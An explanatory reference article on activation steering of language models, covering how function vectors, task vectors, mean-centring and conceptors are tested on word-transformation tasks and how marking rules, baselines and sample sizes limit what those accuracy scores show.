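# Evaluating activation steering on simple word-transformation tasks: accuracy by layer and the limits of toy benchmarks

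## What are the word tasks, and how is a model steered on them?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its trained weights alone. Its uses include making a model refuse requests and making it more truthful (Nadaf, 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*). Researchers first test many steering methods on much simpler word tasks, in which the model has to turn one word or short name into another by a fixed rule or association, such as "hot" into "cold" or "go" into "went". They steer the model at each layer in turn and plot the share of words it gets right.

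### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Much of the work on word tasks uses GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 with 28 layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its vector for each token holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the most probable one is its prediction of what comes next.

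Each layer has two parts. The attention heads, of which GPT-J has 16 per layer, carry information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information through it. The formula below comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who also introduced the standard set of word tasks. It gives the vector at the last token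 after layer $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output vector, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$.

Steering works because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A vector added from outside enters the stream in the same way as an attention head's output, and later layers take it as input along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so a single addition at one layer can affect all the layers after it.

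The method also needs in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The prompt never says to name a colour, and no weights change. At the final arrow, the model has to combine the word "corn" with the rule implied by the earlier pairs, which is to name the colour. The arrow contains neither, so attention heads must bring both from earlier in the prompt. Steering on word tasks starts from the guess that a researcher can extract the rule from the final token's vector and apply it in a prompt that has no examples.

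### The six tasks

Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 tasks and reported their main results on six, which several later papers have reused as a set.

| Task | What the model must give | Example | Origin of the word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | the opposite | hot → cold | 2,398 pairs from an existing dataset of opposites |
| Capitalise | the same word with a capital first letter | word → Word | a word list from ChatGPT |
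| Country-capital | the capital city | France → Paris | 197 pairs from ChatGPT |
| English-French | the French translation | dog → chien | 4,705 pairs from an existing translation dataset |
| Present-past | the simple past | go → went | verbs from ChatGPT, with corrections by hand |
| Singular-plural | the plural | cat → cats | the researchers' own list |

The six tasks look similar but involve different operations. Nadaf classifies finding an antonym as retrieving a stored association between words, and naming a capital as retrieving a fact about the world, and groups translation with the factual tasks. Past tenses and plurals mostly follow grammatical rules, while capitalising depends on a word's characters and not its meaning. A method that steers well on all six therefore handles some variety, though each answer is only one or two words long.

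Todd and colleagues cleaned the word pairs. When a word had more than one answer, as "simple" did with the antonyms "difficult" and "complex", they asked GPT-4 to choose one and checked the choice by hand. They kept only antonym pairs in which both words are single tokens, and they removed cognates from the translation pairs because a model can get close to many of those by copying its input. Having one answer per word makes marking easy, but it counts a valid opposite as an error if GPT-4 dropped it.

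The rest of the 40 or so tasks are broader and include judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news stories by topic, matching athletes to their sports, answering multiple-choice questions and picking the first item from a list. Other groups have built similar sets of tasks. Hendel and colleagues used 18, including giving the next letter of the alphabet, and allowed only single-token answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes two-way tasks, in which the model must answer "went" when given "go" and "go" when given "went".

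Researchers still use such suites regularly. Nadaf ran 12 word tasks on models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, ran the original six on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1, alongside tests of broad behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All of these models have public weights and at most nine billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give to users of commercial systems.

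### The simplest test, step by step

To demonstrate antonyms, for example, the researcher first writes prompts that stop just before an answer, such as the very short "hot:cold, old:". Todd and colleagues put ten pairs into each prompt and used 100 prompts per task. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first, so the activations come from runs in which it was producing antonyms.

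Next, the model processes each prompt, and the researcher records the residual stream at the final token (here the colon after "old") at one chosen layer. The mean of these recordings is the layer average, the simplest steering vector there is:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} \mathbf{h}_\ell(p)$$

$P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$, $|P_t|$ is the number of prompts in it, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell(p)$ is the vector the model computes at the last token of prompt $p$ after layer $\ell$.

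Taking a mean helps separate the rule from the particular word at the end of each prompt, since any single recording mixes the two. That word differs from prompt to prompt ("old", "wet", "early"), so its traces should largely cancel. What the prompts share should remain, which includes the antonym rule but also the colons and commas, and a constant offset that a model's activations show on almost any text. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtract that offset before they steer, which is one of several refinements of the basic method.

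Now the steering itself. The model receives a word that did not appear in the demonstrations, followed by a colon and nothing else: "tall:", for example. This is a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with no worked examples. When the computation has passed layer $\ell$, the researcher adds the layer average to the vector at the colon:

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \beta\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_\ell^{\,t}$$

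The number $\beta$ is the steering strength. Todd and colleagues add the average unscaled, so $\beta = 1$. Razdan and Balamurugan fix $\beta$ at 2.3. Nadaf, whose vector is the difference between the mean activations with and without demonstrations, tries values from 0.5 to 5. After this addition, the layers after $\ell$ process the altered vector as usual. If the steering works, the most probable next token is "short". In Jorgensen and colleagues' example, steering the prompt "England:" with a vector from country-capital prompts should produce "London".

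A short program checks whether the model's top token matches the start of the reference answer. The share of test words that match is the accuracy for the steered layer. Repeating this at each layer, which is called a layer sweep, shows how accuracy changes with depth.

When Todd and colleagues added the antonym average at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym for 24.3% of the test words. They were surprised that the method worked at all. The prompt contains no instruction or example, and the only trace of the task is an average of states from other prompts about other words. Because most answers were still wrong, they looked for a better vector and built one, which they called a function vector, from the outputs of a few attention heads. Hendel and colleagues, working at the same time, replaced the vector at the final token with one from a demonstration prompt, whereas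 the layer-average test adds to it.

### Why researchers use word tasks

A word task has a known answer, such as "London" for the capital of England, so a program can mark the responses. Marking behaviour takes more work. In the behavioural half of their study, Razdan and Balamurugan generated 1,920 responses to see how steering changed traits such as sycophancy and optimism. They asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score how strongly each response expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini also scored coherence, but its instructions were contradictory. They told it to disregard factual accuracy but reserved the top score for answers free of hallucinations. The researchers had to write a new rubric and have a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 960 of the responses. No human checked either model's scores.

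Word tasks also take little compute, because each test word needs only one pass through the model and one token of output. A sweep over GPT-J's 28 layers, with six tasks and five random seeds, produces 840 accuracy figures without the model writing a single sentence. Very small teams can therefore run large experiments. Nadaf, an independent researcher and sole author, extracted steering vectors from one wording of a task and tested them on another, for 4,032 pairings across six models.

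Without steering, the models rarely answer the bare prompt correctly. GPT-J averaged 5.5% accuracy over the six tasks, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX averaged 6.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 averaged 8.2%. Since a model more than ten times the size of GPT-J did hardly any better, the problem seems to lie in the prompt. "England:" might introduce a capital city, but it might as easily introduce a football score or a dictionary entry. The models do know the answers, because Todd and colleagues counted only test words that the model got right when it saw ten examples first. The bare prompt doesn't indicate the task, so the steering vector has to. The steered and unsteered runs are otherwise identical, so any gain in accuracy is an effect of the added vector. The test is therefore causal, and shows more than that information about the task is present somewhere in the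 activations.

However, the unsteered model starts low only when the prompt reveals little about the task. Todd and colleagues also tested shuffled-label prompts, which mix up the answers to the ten examples, and GPT-J got 39.1% right on these without steering. A list of countries with the wrong capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital. Nadaf's prompts name the task outright, as in "The opposite of tall is". The more the prompt reveals, the less the steering vector has to add, so a gain over the unsteered model means something different in each setting.

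### From single words to human values

Researchers who steer models to form plurals are seldom interested in plurals themselves. In *Steering Large Language Models Using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) proposed steering with a conceptor instead of a vector. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to a set of activations that keeps the directions in which those activations are large and shrinks the others. They tested this on the tasks of Todd and colleagues, and suggested at the end of the paper that it could help align language models with human values.

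Turning "go" into "went" is far removed from human values. The suggestion follows from the scores only if two things are true. First, high accuracy must reflect something about how the model works, and not mainly the marking scheme or a lucky choice of layer and strength. Second, methods that do well on single words must also do well on free text, where there is no single right answer and the model may already have an instruction. The rest of this reference examines how far each of these holds.

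This already has practical consequences, because researchers reuse settings from one kind of test in the other. Razdan and Balamurugan applied the settings that Postmus and Abreu had used on GPT-J to sycophancy and six other traits in newer models. They meant to damp the directions that the conceptor associates with each trait. But when they worked out the effect of the complete operation at those settings, they found that it enlarged deviations from the trait's average activation in every direction, for all 21 combinations of model and trait.

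## How is a steered answer marked right or wrong?

Studies of word tasks differ in how much of the model's answer they compare with the reference answer. They may check a single token, the first word, or whether the reference answer appears anywhere in a span of several tokens. The same response can pass in one study and fail in another, so accuracies from different papers are often not comparable.

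### The rules in use

Todd and colleagues use first-token accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the model's top token matches the first token of the reference answer. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use the same rule to keep their results comparable. The rule covers the whole of a single-token answer such as "short", but only the start of a longer one. For example, Costa Rica's capital is San José and El Salvador's is San Salvador. If the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) treats "San" as one token, a model that produces it is marked right for both countries, even if it would have gone on to mix up the two cities.

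In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compare first words instead. This makes the score less dependent on the tokeniser, though "San" is still marked correct for either capital.

Nadaf lets the model write up to five tokens on most tasks and searches them for the reference answer. A correct answer can then count even if it follows "the" or a quotation mark, but the search can also accept wrong answers. "Unhappy" contains "happy", so a program looking for the opposite of "sad" would accept a word that means the same as "sad". The problem is worse in a task that asks for the first letter of a word. Every word contains its own first letter, so if the program applies the search literally, a model can pass by repeating the word. The scores on this task do look odd, since the instruction-tuned version of Gemma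 2 reached 74.8% with steering but only 15% with five worked examples in the prompt. Copying might explain part of that gap, and the raw outputs would show whether it does.

| Rule | Used by | A response is correct if | Wrong responses that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Todd and colleagues; Postmus and Abreu | the top next token equals the reference's first token | other answers with the same first token |
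| First word | Brumley and colleagues | its first word equals the reference's first word | other answers with the same first word |
| Search of a few tokens | Nadaf | the reference appears anywhere in the next few tokens | longer words that contain the reference |
| Three-letter prefix | Razdan and Balamurugan | the next token starts with the reference's first three letters, ignoring case | in some tasks, the input word itself |

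All these rules give a yes or a no. Todd and colleagues also use a graded measure, which is the rise in the right answer's probability when they change the model's activations:

$$\Delta = f_{\text{changed}}(p)[y] - f(p)[y]$$

Here $f(p)[y]$ is the probability that the unchanged model assigns to the right answer $y$ after prompt $p$. They use this measure to find the attention heads that matter most. They run the model on a shuffled-label prompt, replace one head's output with its average from correct demonstrations, and measure how much the probability rises. On average, the most influential head in GPT-J raised it by about five percentage points, and the one in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by less than four. Changes that small seldom alter the top token, so most of them would not show up in accuracy.

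The margin is another graded measure. It is the raw score $z_y$ that the model gives to the right token, minus the score of the best wrong one:

$$m = z_y - \max_{y' \neq y} z_{y'}$$

First-token accuracy is the share of test words for which the margin $m$ is above zero. The margin also shows how close the model came when it missed. If steering lifts "short" from 1% to 20% while another token stays at 30%, the margin rises even though accuracy stays the same.

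### One reference answer, several right ones

The word lists keep one answer per word, so a valid alternative counts as an error. When Todd and colleagues steered GPT-J with an antonym vector, the model completed 'The word "limitless", means' with "finite". "Limited" would have been just as good, but only one of the two can be the reference. Translation has the same problem. The Spanish for "answer" is "respuesta" as a noun and "contestar" as a verb, and the original translation data included both.

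A model can therefore do a task well and still score far below 100%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was marked right on 96% of past tenses in Nadaf's tests, but on 76% of antonyms and 58% of synonyms. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct, because a word may have half a dozen synonyms while a verb usually has one past tense.

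### The three-letter rule and copying

Razdan and Balamurugan describe their marking rule in an appendix. The program takes the most likely next token, strips the surrounding spaces and converts it to lower case. The token passes if it begins with the first three letters of the lowercased reference answer, or with the whole answer if that is shorter. They note that this does not test the full answer, and that it ignores letter case even in the capitalise task, which is meant to test it.

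They do not discuss which other answers the rule accepts, but these are easy to work out by hand. The table below shows how the rule marks the answer if the model repeats the input word instead of transforming it.

| Input → reference | Letters the rule looks for | Does copying the input pass? |
|---|---|---|
| word → Word | wor | yes |
| walk → walked | wal | yes |
| cat → cats | cat | yes |
| go → went | wen | no |
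| hot → cold | col | no |
| France → Paris | par | no |
| dog → chien | chi | no |

Copying the input word passes for nearly every word in the capitalise task. It also passes for most regular verbs and nouns, because English puts "-ed" and "-s" at the end, and for some irregular verbs, such as "build" and "built". It fails for "sing" and "mouse", whose vowels change within the first three letters. Copying usually fails for antonyms and French translations, since the answer is a different word. It also fails for most capitals, although "Brazil" passes for Brasília and "Algeria" for Algiers.

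Razdan and Balamurugan compared conceptors with the layer average on six tasks in three models. The conceptor matched or beat the average in 14 of the 18 comparisons. However, nine of the 18 come from the three tasks in which copying the input is often marked right. In those, a method could win just by making the model repeat its input more reliably, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened. Razdan and Balamurugan present the comparison as a record of an earlier protocol, not as a proper benchmark.

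The rule can also mark a correct answer wrong. The program looks for three letters at the start of the first piece, so it rejects the right word if the tokeniser makes that piece only one or two letters long.

First-token accuracy is harder to pass by copying, because "word" and "Word" are normally different tokens. But tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rarer forms, including many capitalised words. If a tokeniser splits "Gadget" into "G" and "adget", the program checks only that the model's first token is "G". Copying "gadget" still fails, so the test does measure capitalising, but any other word that the tokeniser starts with a lone "G" would also pass. If the tokeniser splits both "walrus" and "walruses" after "wal", the singular and plural share a first token, and a model asked for the plural can pass by copying the singular.

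Nadaf's search is case-sensitive in the capitalise task, so copying "word" unchanged fails. The program looks for the complete reference answer, so "walk" fails for "walked" and "cat" fails for "cats".

### Testing only words the model already gets right

Because Todd and colleagues test only words that the model gets right after ten worked examples, they treat the accuracy as the share of the model's existing ability that the vector brings out. To convert it into accuracy on all words, let $a$ be the model's accuracy with ten examples, $s$ the steered accuracy on the words that pass this filter, and $r$ the steered accuracy on the rest:

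$$\text{accuracy on all words} = a\,s + (1-a)\,r$$

If the model gets 80% of the words right from examples, and steering gets half of those right and none of the others, the filtered score is 50% and the accuracy on all words is 40%.

The filter makes sense because a steering vector can't be expected to supply a country's capital if GPT-J hasn't learned it. Counting that country would treat a gap in the model's knowledge as a failure of the vector. The filter also removes some of the antonyms for which the model gives a different valid opposite. When Todd and colleagues repeated GPT-J's layer sweeps without the filter, accuracy dropped only slightly on a few tasks.

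With the filter, the ten-example prompt scores 100% by design, so steering can never do better than examples. Todd and colleagues did not apply the filter to a set of list tasks, and steering sometimes did better on those. In one of these tasks, the model had to pick the last country in a list and name its capital. GPT-J did this correctly 32% of the time from ten examples and 60% when steered with a vector made by adding and subtracting the vectors of three simpler tasks.

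### How much the prompt gives away

A vector's measured effect can depend heavily on the prompt. Adding the layer average at layer 9 raises GPT-J's accuracy by only 4 points on zero-shot prompts (from 5.5% unsteered), but by about 40 points on shuffled-label prompts (from 39.1%). The function vector adds about 52 points in both settings.

So a researcher who tested the layer average only on shuffled-label prompts would think it a good method, while one who used only zero-shot prompts would think it nearly useless. A likely explanation is that it works only with the help of the clues that remain in a shuffled-label prompt.

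Shuffling may leave some examples correct. If the program shuffles the answers at random, on average one lands back beside its own word, however many pairs the prompt contains. Todd and colleagues use ten pairs in a prompt, so about one in ten would still be correct, compared with about one in three for Brumley and colleagues, who use three pairs. They describe the shuffle as random and mention no step that removes these accidental matches.

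Percentage-point gains also don't show how much room for improvement each prompt leaves. GPT-J starts 94.5 points below a perfect score on zero-shot prompts, and the function vector closes 55% of that gap. On shuffled-label prompts it starts 60.9 points below, and the vector closes 85% of the gap.

### The natural-sentence test

Todd and colleagues also tried the vectors in ordinary sentences, which look nothing like the demonstrations. They put a test word into a sentence, added the function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J, and kept adding it at each new token. An answer counted as correct if a simple text search found the reference answer within five generated tokens. The table gives the results for antonyms, where x stands for the test word.

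| Sentence to complete | No steering | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer passage in which the writer finds "x" in a book and looks it up, ending "it turns out that it means" | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

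The steered scores range from 46% to 68%, close to or above the 48.2% that the same vector reaches on zero-shot prompts. This is good evidence that the vector does not depend on the question-and-answer layout of the demonstrations.

However, an answer can be marked correct even when it makes the sentence false. The last sentence in the table needs a synonym, but an antonym is (counted as) a success. In one example, GPT-J wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct", which is false. The first sentence has the same problem, since "limitless" does not mean "finite". The test measures whether the vector can force an antonym into a sentence that needs something else, not whether the model writes something true. This is informative for research on control because it shows that the vector can override the prompt.

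The length of the search window also affects the scores. The sentence "When I think of x, I usually" gave the lowest scores for capitalising, French translation, past tenses and plurals. Its past-tense score was 16.1%, compared with at least 49% for the other four sentences. GPT-J tends to continue this sentence with "think of", which uses two of the five tokens before any answer appears. This may explain some of the low scores, though antonyms did well in the same sentence. For capital cities, Todd and colleagues allowed ten tokens. One steered completion was "I was in the capital, St. George's", and a five-token search would have stopped before the city's name.

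Checking more of the generated text makes a wrong answer more likely to pass and an unsteered model more likely to be right by accident. Without steering, GPT-J named the capital 23.2% of the time when the sentence was "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", because a capital is a natural thing to recommend. For natural sentences, Brumley and colleagues accept the reference anywhere in the generated text because some of these prompts make the model write "a" or "the" first.

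### Baselines

An accuracy means little without something to compare it with, and four comparisons are especially useful.

Brumley and colleagues tested several vectors on the capitalise task in a chat version of Llama 2. Without steering, the model scored 28.8%. One version of the in-context vector, an alternative to the function vector, lowered the score to 25.9%, while the function vector raised it to 97.1%, a gain of 68 points. The unsteered score may be so high because the prompt ends in "A:", after which people usually start with a capital letter.

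The copying baseline doesn't need a model. The marking program scores the input words as if they were answers, and the result shows how often an unchanged word counts as correct. With the three-letter rule, the score for capitalising would be close to 100%.

Adding any large vector to the residual stream disturbs the model, which may be enough to change the top-ranked token. A researcher can check for this by adding a random vector of the same length. If accuracy rises by as much, the gain did not come from the information in the demonstrations. A stricter check uses a vector from another task, such as a country-capital vector added to antonym prompts. That vector has the same traces of layout and punctuation as the antonym vector, but the wrong rule.

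**Worked examples in the prompt** show what the model can do when it learns the task in the ordinary way. Nadaf reports this baseline and the unsteered one, and the table below gives the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of the gap between the two baselines that steering closes. The steered figures are averages over eight prompt wordings, at the best layer and strength found for each.

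| Task | No steering | Steering | Five examples | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 76% | 93% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88% | 92% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 96% | 85% |
| Country-capital | 8% | 66.5% | 84% | 77% |
| Capitalise | 7% | 41.3% | 86% | 43% |

Steered accuracy is much lower on antonyms than on past tenses. But the model also does worse on antonyms when given examples, so steering closes a larger share of the gap between its unsteered accuracy and its accuracy with examples. Accuracy rises by the most percentage points on the country-capital task, mostly because the unsteered model does so poorly on it.

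Scores with worked examples can also reveal a faulty test. Given five examples, the base version of Mistral 7B that Nadaf tested named 18% of capital cities correctly, compared with 84% for Llama and 100% for Gemma. On capitalising words, it scored 8%, compared with 86% for Llama. Yet it translated 76% of words into Spanish, so it could probably name the capital of France and write a capital letter. The prompt format or the marking seems a likelier cause of the low scores than a lack of ability. If so, Mistral's low steered scores on those tasks are weak evidence about steering. For a task with few possible answers, such as naming an object's colour, researchers should also check what score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Todd and colleagues do this, and leave out tasks on which the model cannot beat that score when given ten examples.

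### How many test words?

Even a perfect marking rule gives an uncertain score when the test is short. If a method's true accuracy is $p$ and the researcher tests it on $n$ independently chosen words, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points with 32 words and 1.6 with 1,000. A rough 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 50% on 32 words is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

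Razdan and Balamurugan used 32 test prompts per task, so each word counts for 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. They averaged over three random seeds, which changed the demonstrations and the order of the test prompts but kept the same 32 prompts. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of luck in choosing demonstrations, but not the uncertainty from testing only 32 words. Comparing two methods on the same words is more precise than comparing them on different words, because the easy and hard items are the same for both, but a gap of one or two words is still weak evidence. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also biases scores upwards.

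Postmus and Abreu used 1,000 test prompts per run, drawing the same word pairs more than once when a task had fewer than 1,000. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 test prompts from a list of 95 pairs, the size of Nadaf's antonym list. Each pair comes up about ten times. With the same vector, the model's top token for a given prompt is always the same, so every repeat gets the same mark and adds no information. The sample size for judging how the method would do on new words is at best 95, and the standard error is at least 5.1 points instead of 1.6. Nadaf actually used 50 test prompts for each wording, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points.

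The problem does arise for the capitals in Postmus and Abreu's study. The dataset has 197 countries, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is at least 3.6 points, however many prompts they draw. Their five repeated runs don't help much, because every run uses the same list. The short list also makes it hard to keep test words out of the demonstrations. For each run they draw 1,000 demonstration pairs, ten for each of 100 prompts, and a random draw of that size would leave out only one or two of the 197 countries. They describe no separate set of test countries, so nearly every tested country had probably already appeared with its capital in the prompts that produced the steering vector.

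## How do the main steering methods work, and what do they score?

In every method, a researcher first runs the model on prompts that demonstrate a task and records some of its activations. The methods differ in which activations they use and how they apply them to the test prompt. In the table below, $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's own activation vector at the last token of the test prompt, at the steered layer.

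| Method | What the researcher computes | What replaces $\mathbf{h}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer average | the mean residual-stream vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ over demonstration prompts | $\mathbf{h} + \beta\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ |
| Function vector | the sum $\mathbf{v}$ of the mean outputs of a few attention heads | $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}$ |
| Task vector | the residual-stream vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ from one demonstration prompt | $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ |
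| Mean-centred average | the layer average minus the model's average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ on ordinary text | $\mathbf{h} + \beta(\bar{\mathbf{h}} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$ |
| Conceptor | a matrix $C$ fitted to the recorded vectors | $\beta C\mathbf{h}$ |

These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their best-known scores come from GPT-J. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies still take their baselines and settings from them.

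### Function vectors

The layer average mixes information about the rule with information about the prompt's punctuation and layout. To isolate the rule, Todd and colleagues looked at the attention heads, which carry it from the examples to the final token.

They first average the output of each head over the demonstration prompts for a task. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, this gives

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

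Next, Todd and colleagues put one head's average output into a shuffled-label prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If this makes "short" more likely after "tall:", the head probably carries information about antonyms. They test GPT-J's 448 heads one at a time, averaging each head's effect over many prompts and tasks.

The ten heads with the largest average effect form the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their mean outputs:

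$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The same ten heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Most of them are in the early-middle layers, and at the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, where one would expect evidence of the rule. For larger models, Todd and colleagues increase the number of heads roughly in proportion, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

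Adding the vector a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J, gives GPT-J an average zero-shot score of 57.5% over the six tasks, compared with 9.5% for the layer average. GPT-NeoX reaches 57.1% and the large Llama 2 reaches 83.8%. Scores on another 34 tasks are lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The layer average's score of 9.5% understates how well the method can do, because layer 9 doesn't suit it. In tests by Jorgensen and colleagues on the same six tasks, it scored 29.2% at layer 15. The function vector's 57.5% is about twice that score, compared with about six times the score at layer 9.

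Its accuracy also varies widely by task. GPT-J scores 83.2% on capital cities, 70.5% on capitalising and 19.7% on past tenses, with the other three tasks between 44% and 49%. Past tenses are easy for GPT-J when given examples, so the ten heads may leave out much of what the model uses for that task, or layer 9 may be the wrong place to add it.

### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues replace a vector in the model's residual stream instead of adding to it. To make a task vector for naming colours, they give the model some worked examples followed by a dummy word, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They record the residual stream vector at the last arrow after a chosen layer. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the vector at the arrow, after the same layer, with the recorded one.

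The demonstration prompt uses a dummy word because the final arrow can attend to everything before it. If the prompt ended in "Corn", the recorded vector might already contain "Yellow", and steering would only copy the answer across. With "Plum" instead, the model has to take the rule from the task vector and the word from the new prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the last word, but this worked poorly.

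Overwriting deletes whatever the model had computed at the arrow, but the word "Corn" is still represented at its own token, and attention heads in later layers can copy it from there. The method therefore needs enough layers after the edit for this copying to happen. It has no steering strength to choose, and one prompt is enough to make the vector.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models, which were GPT-J and several sizes of LLaMA and Pythia. They used a separate set of words to choose which layer to steer in each model. The steered models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while the unsteered models reached only about 10–20% of it. The table gives some of the GPT-J results.

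| Task | No steering | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Country-capital | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| Present-past | 0% | 76% | 96% |
| English-French | 14% | 34% | 54% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 16% | 100% | 86% |

Without steering, GPT-J already produces the antonym 43% of the time when given a word followed by an arrow, so the task vector adds 25 points, compared with 76 on past tenses. On the next-letter task, the steered model does better than the model given examples, possibly because the example letters distract the model from the letter it has to continue.

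Task vectors can also override a prompt that demonstrates a different task. When the examples showed past tenses and the injected vector came from prompts about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form for 95% of the verbs. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

These scores are higher than those of function vectors on several of the same tasks. However, the two studies differ in word lists, prompt format, permitted answers and choice of layer, so the comparison is only weak evidence of which method is better.

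### Mean-centring

To separate the task from the constant offset in a model's activations, Jorgensen and colleagues write each recorded vector as a sum of three parts:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = s_i\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{n}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the direction that represents the task, $s_i$ is how strongly it appears in prompt $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a shared offset unrelated to the task, and $\mathbf{n}_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that prompt. Over many prompts the $\mathbf{n}_i$ should average out to zero, which leaves a layer average of $\bar{s}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$. Subtracting the model's mean activation on ordinary text removes $\mathbf{b}$.

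A small example shows why the offset does harm. Suppose the offset is $(10, 0)$ and the task direction is $(0, 1)$, so the layer average is $(10, 1)$. The test prompt has no examples, and its vector is roughly $(10, 0)$. Adding the layer average at a strength of 2 gives $(30, 2)$, where the task part is a fifteenth the size of the offset. Adding the centred vector $(0, 1)$ at the same strength gives $(10, 2)$, where the task part is a fifth the size of the offset.

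The ratio matters because each layer of a transformer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it. When the offset triples, everything else in the vector shrinks relative to it. Raising the strength $\beta$ doesn't solve this for the uncentred vector, because the ratio is $\beta / (10 + 10\beta)$, which always stays below a tenth. For the centred vector, the ratio is $\beta/10$, which keeps growing with $\beta$.

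Postmus and Abreu, who followed the same procedure, estimated the centring offset from just 200 short texts. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centring raised the average accuracy in Jorgensen and colleagues' tests from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from capital cities and French translation, and the other four tasks improved only slightly.

Centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most at the layers where the offset is largest, but their measurements did not show this, so their explanation of why centring works is plausible but incomplete. They also suspect that methods that subtract one set of activations from another remove the offset as a side effect. Nadaf's vectors, which are computed this way, would be an example.

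### Conceptors

Averaging reduces 100 recorded activations to a single point, while a conceptor is a matrix that also captures how they spread out. Herbert Jaeger devised conceptors to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu were the first to use them to steer language models on word tasks.

The matrix should return the recorded activations almost unchanged while staying as small as possible. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, write this as a minimisation over all matrices $C$:

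$$\min_C \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - C\mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha^{-2}\lVert C\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the average error in reproducing the activations. The second is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. Without it, the best matrix would be the identity, which leaves the activations unchanged. The aperture $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

To solve this, let $R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}$, the matrix of average products between the components of the activations. The first term then equals the trace of $(I - C)R(I - C)^{\top}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives

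$$-2(I - C)R + 2\alpha^{-2}C = 0$$

and collecting the terms in $C$ gives $C(R + \alpha^{-2}I) = R$, so that

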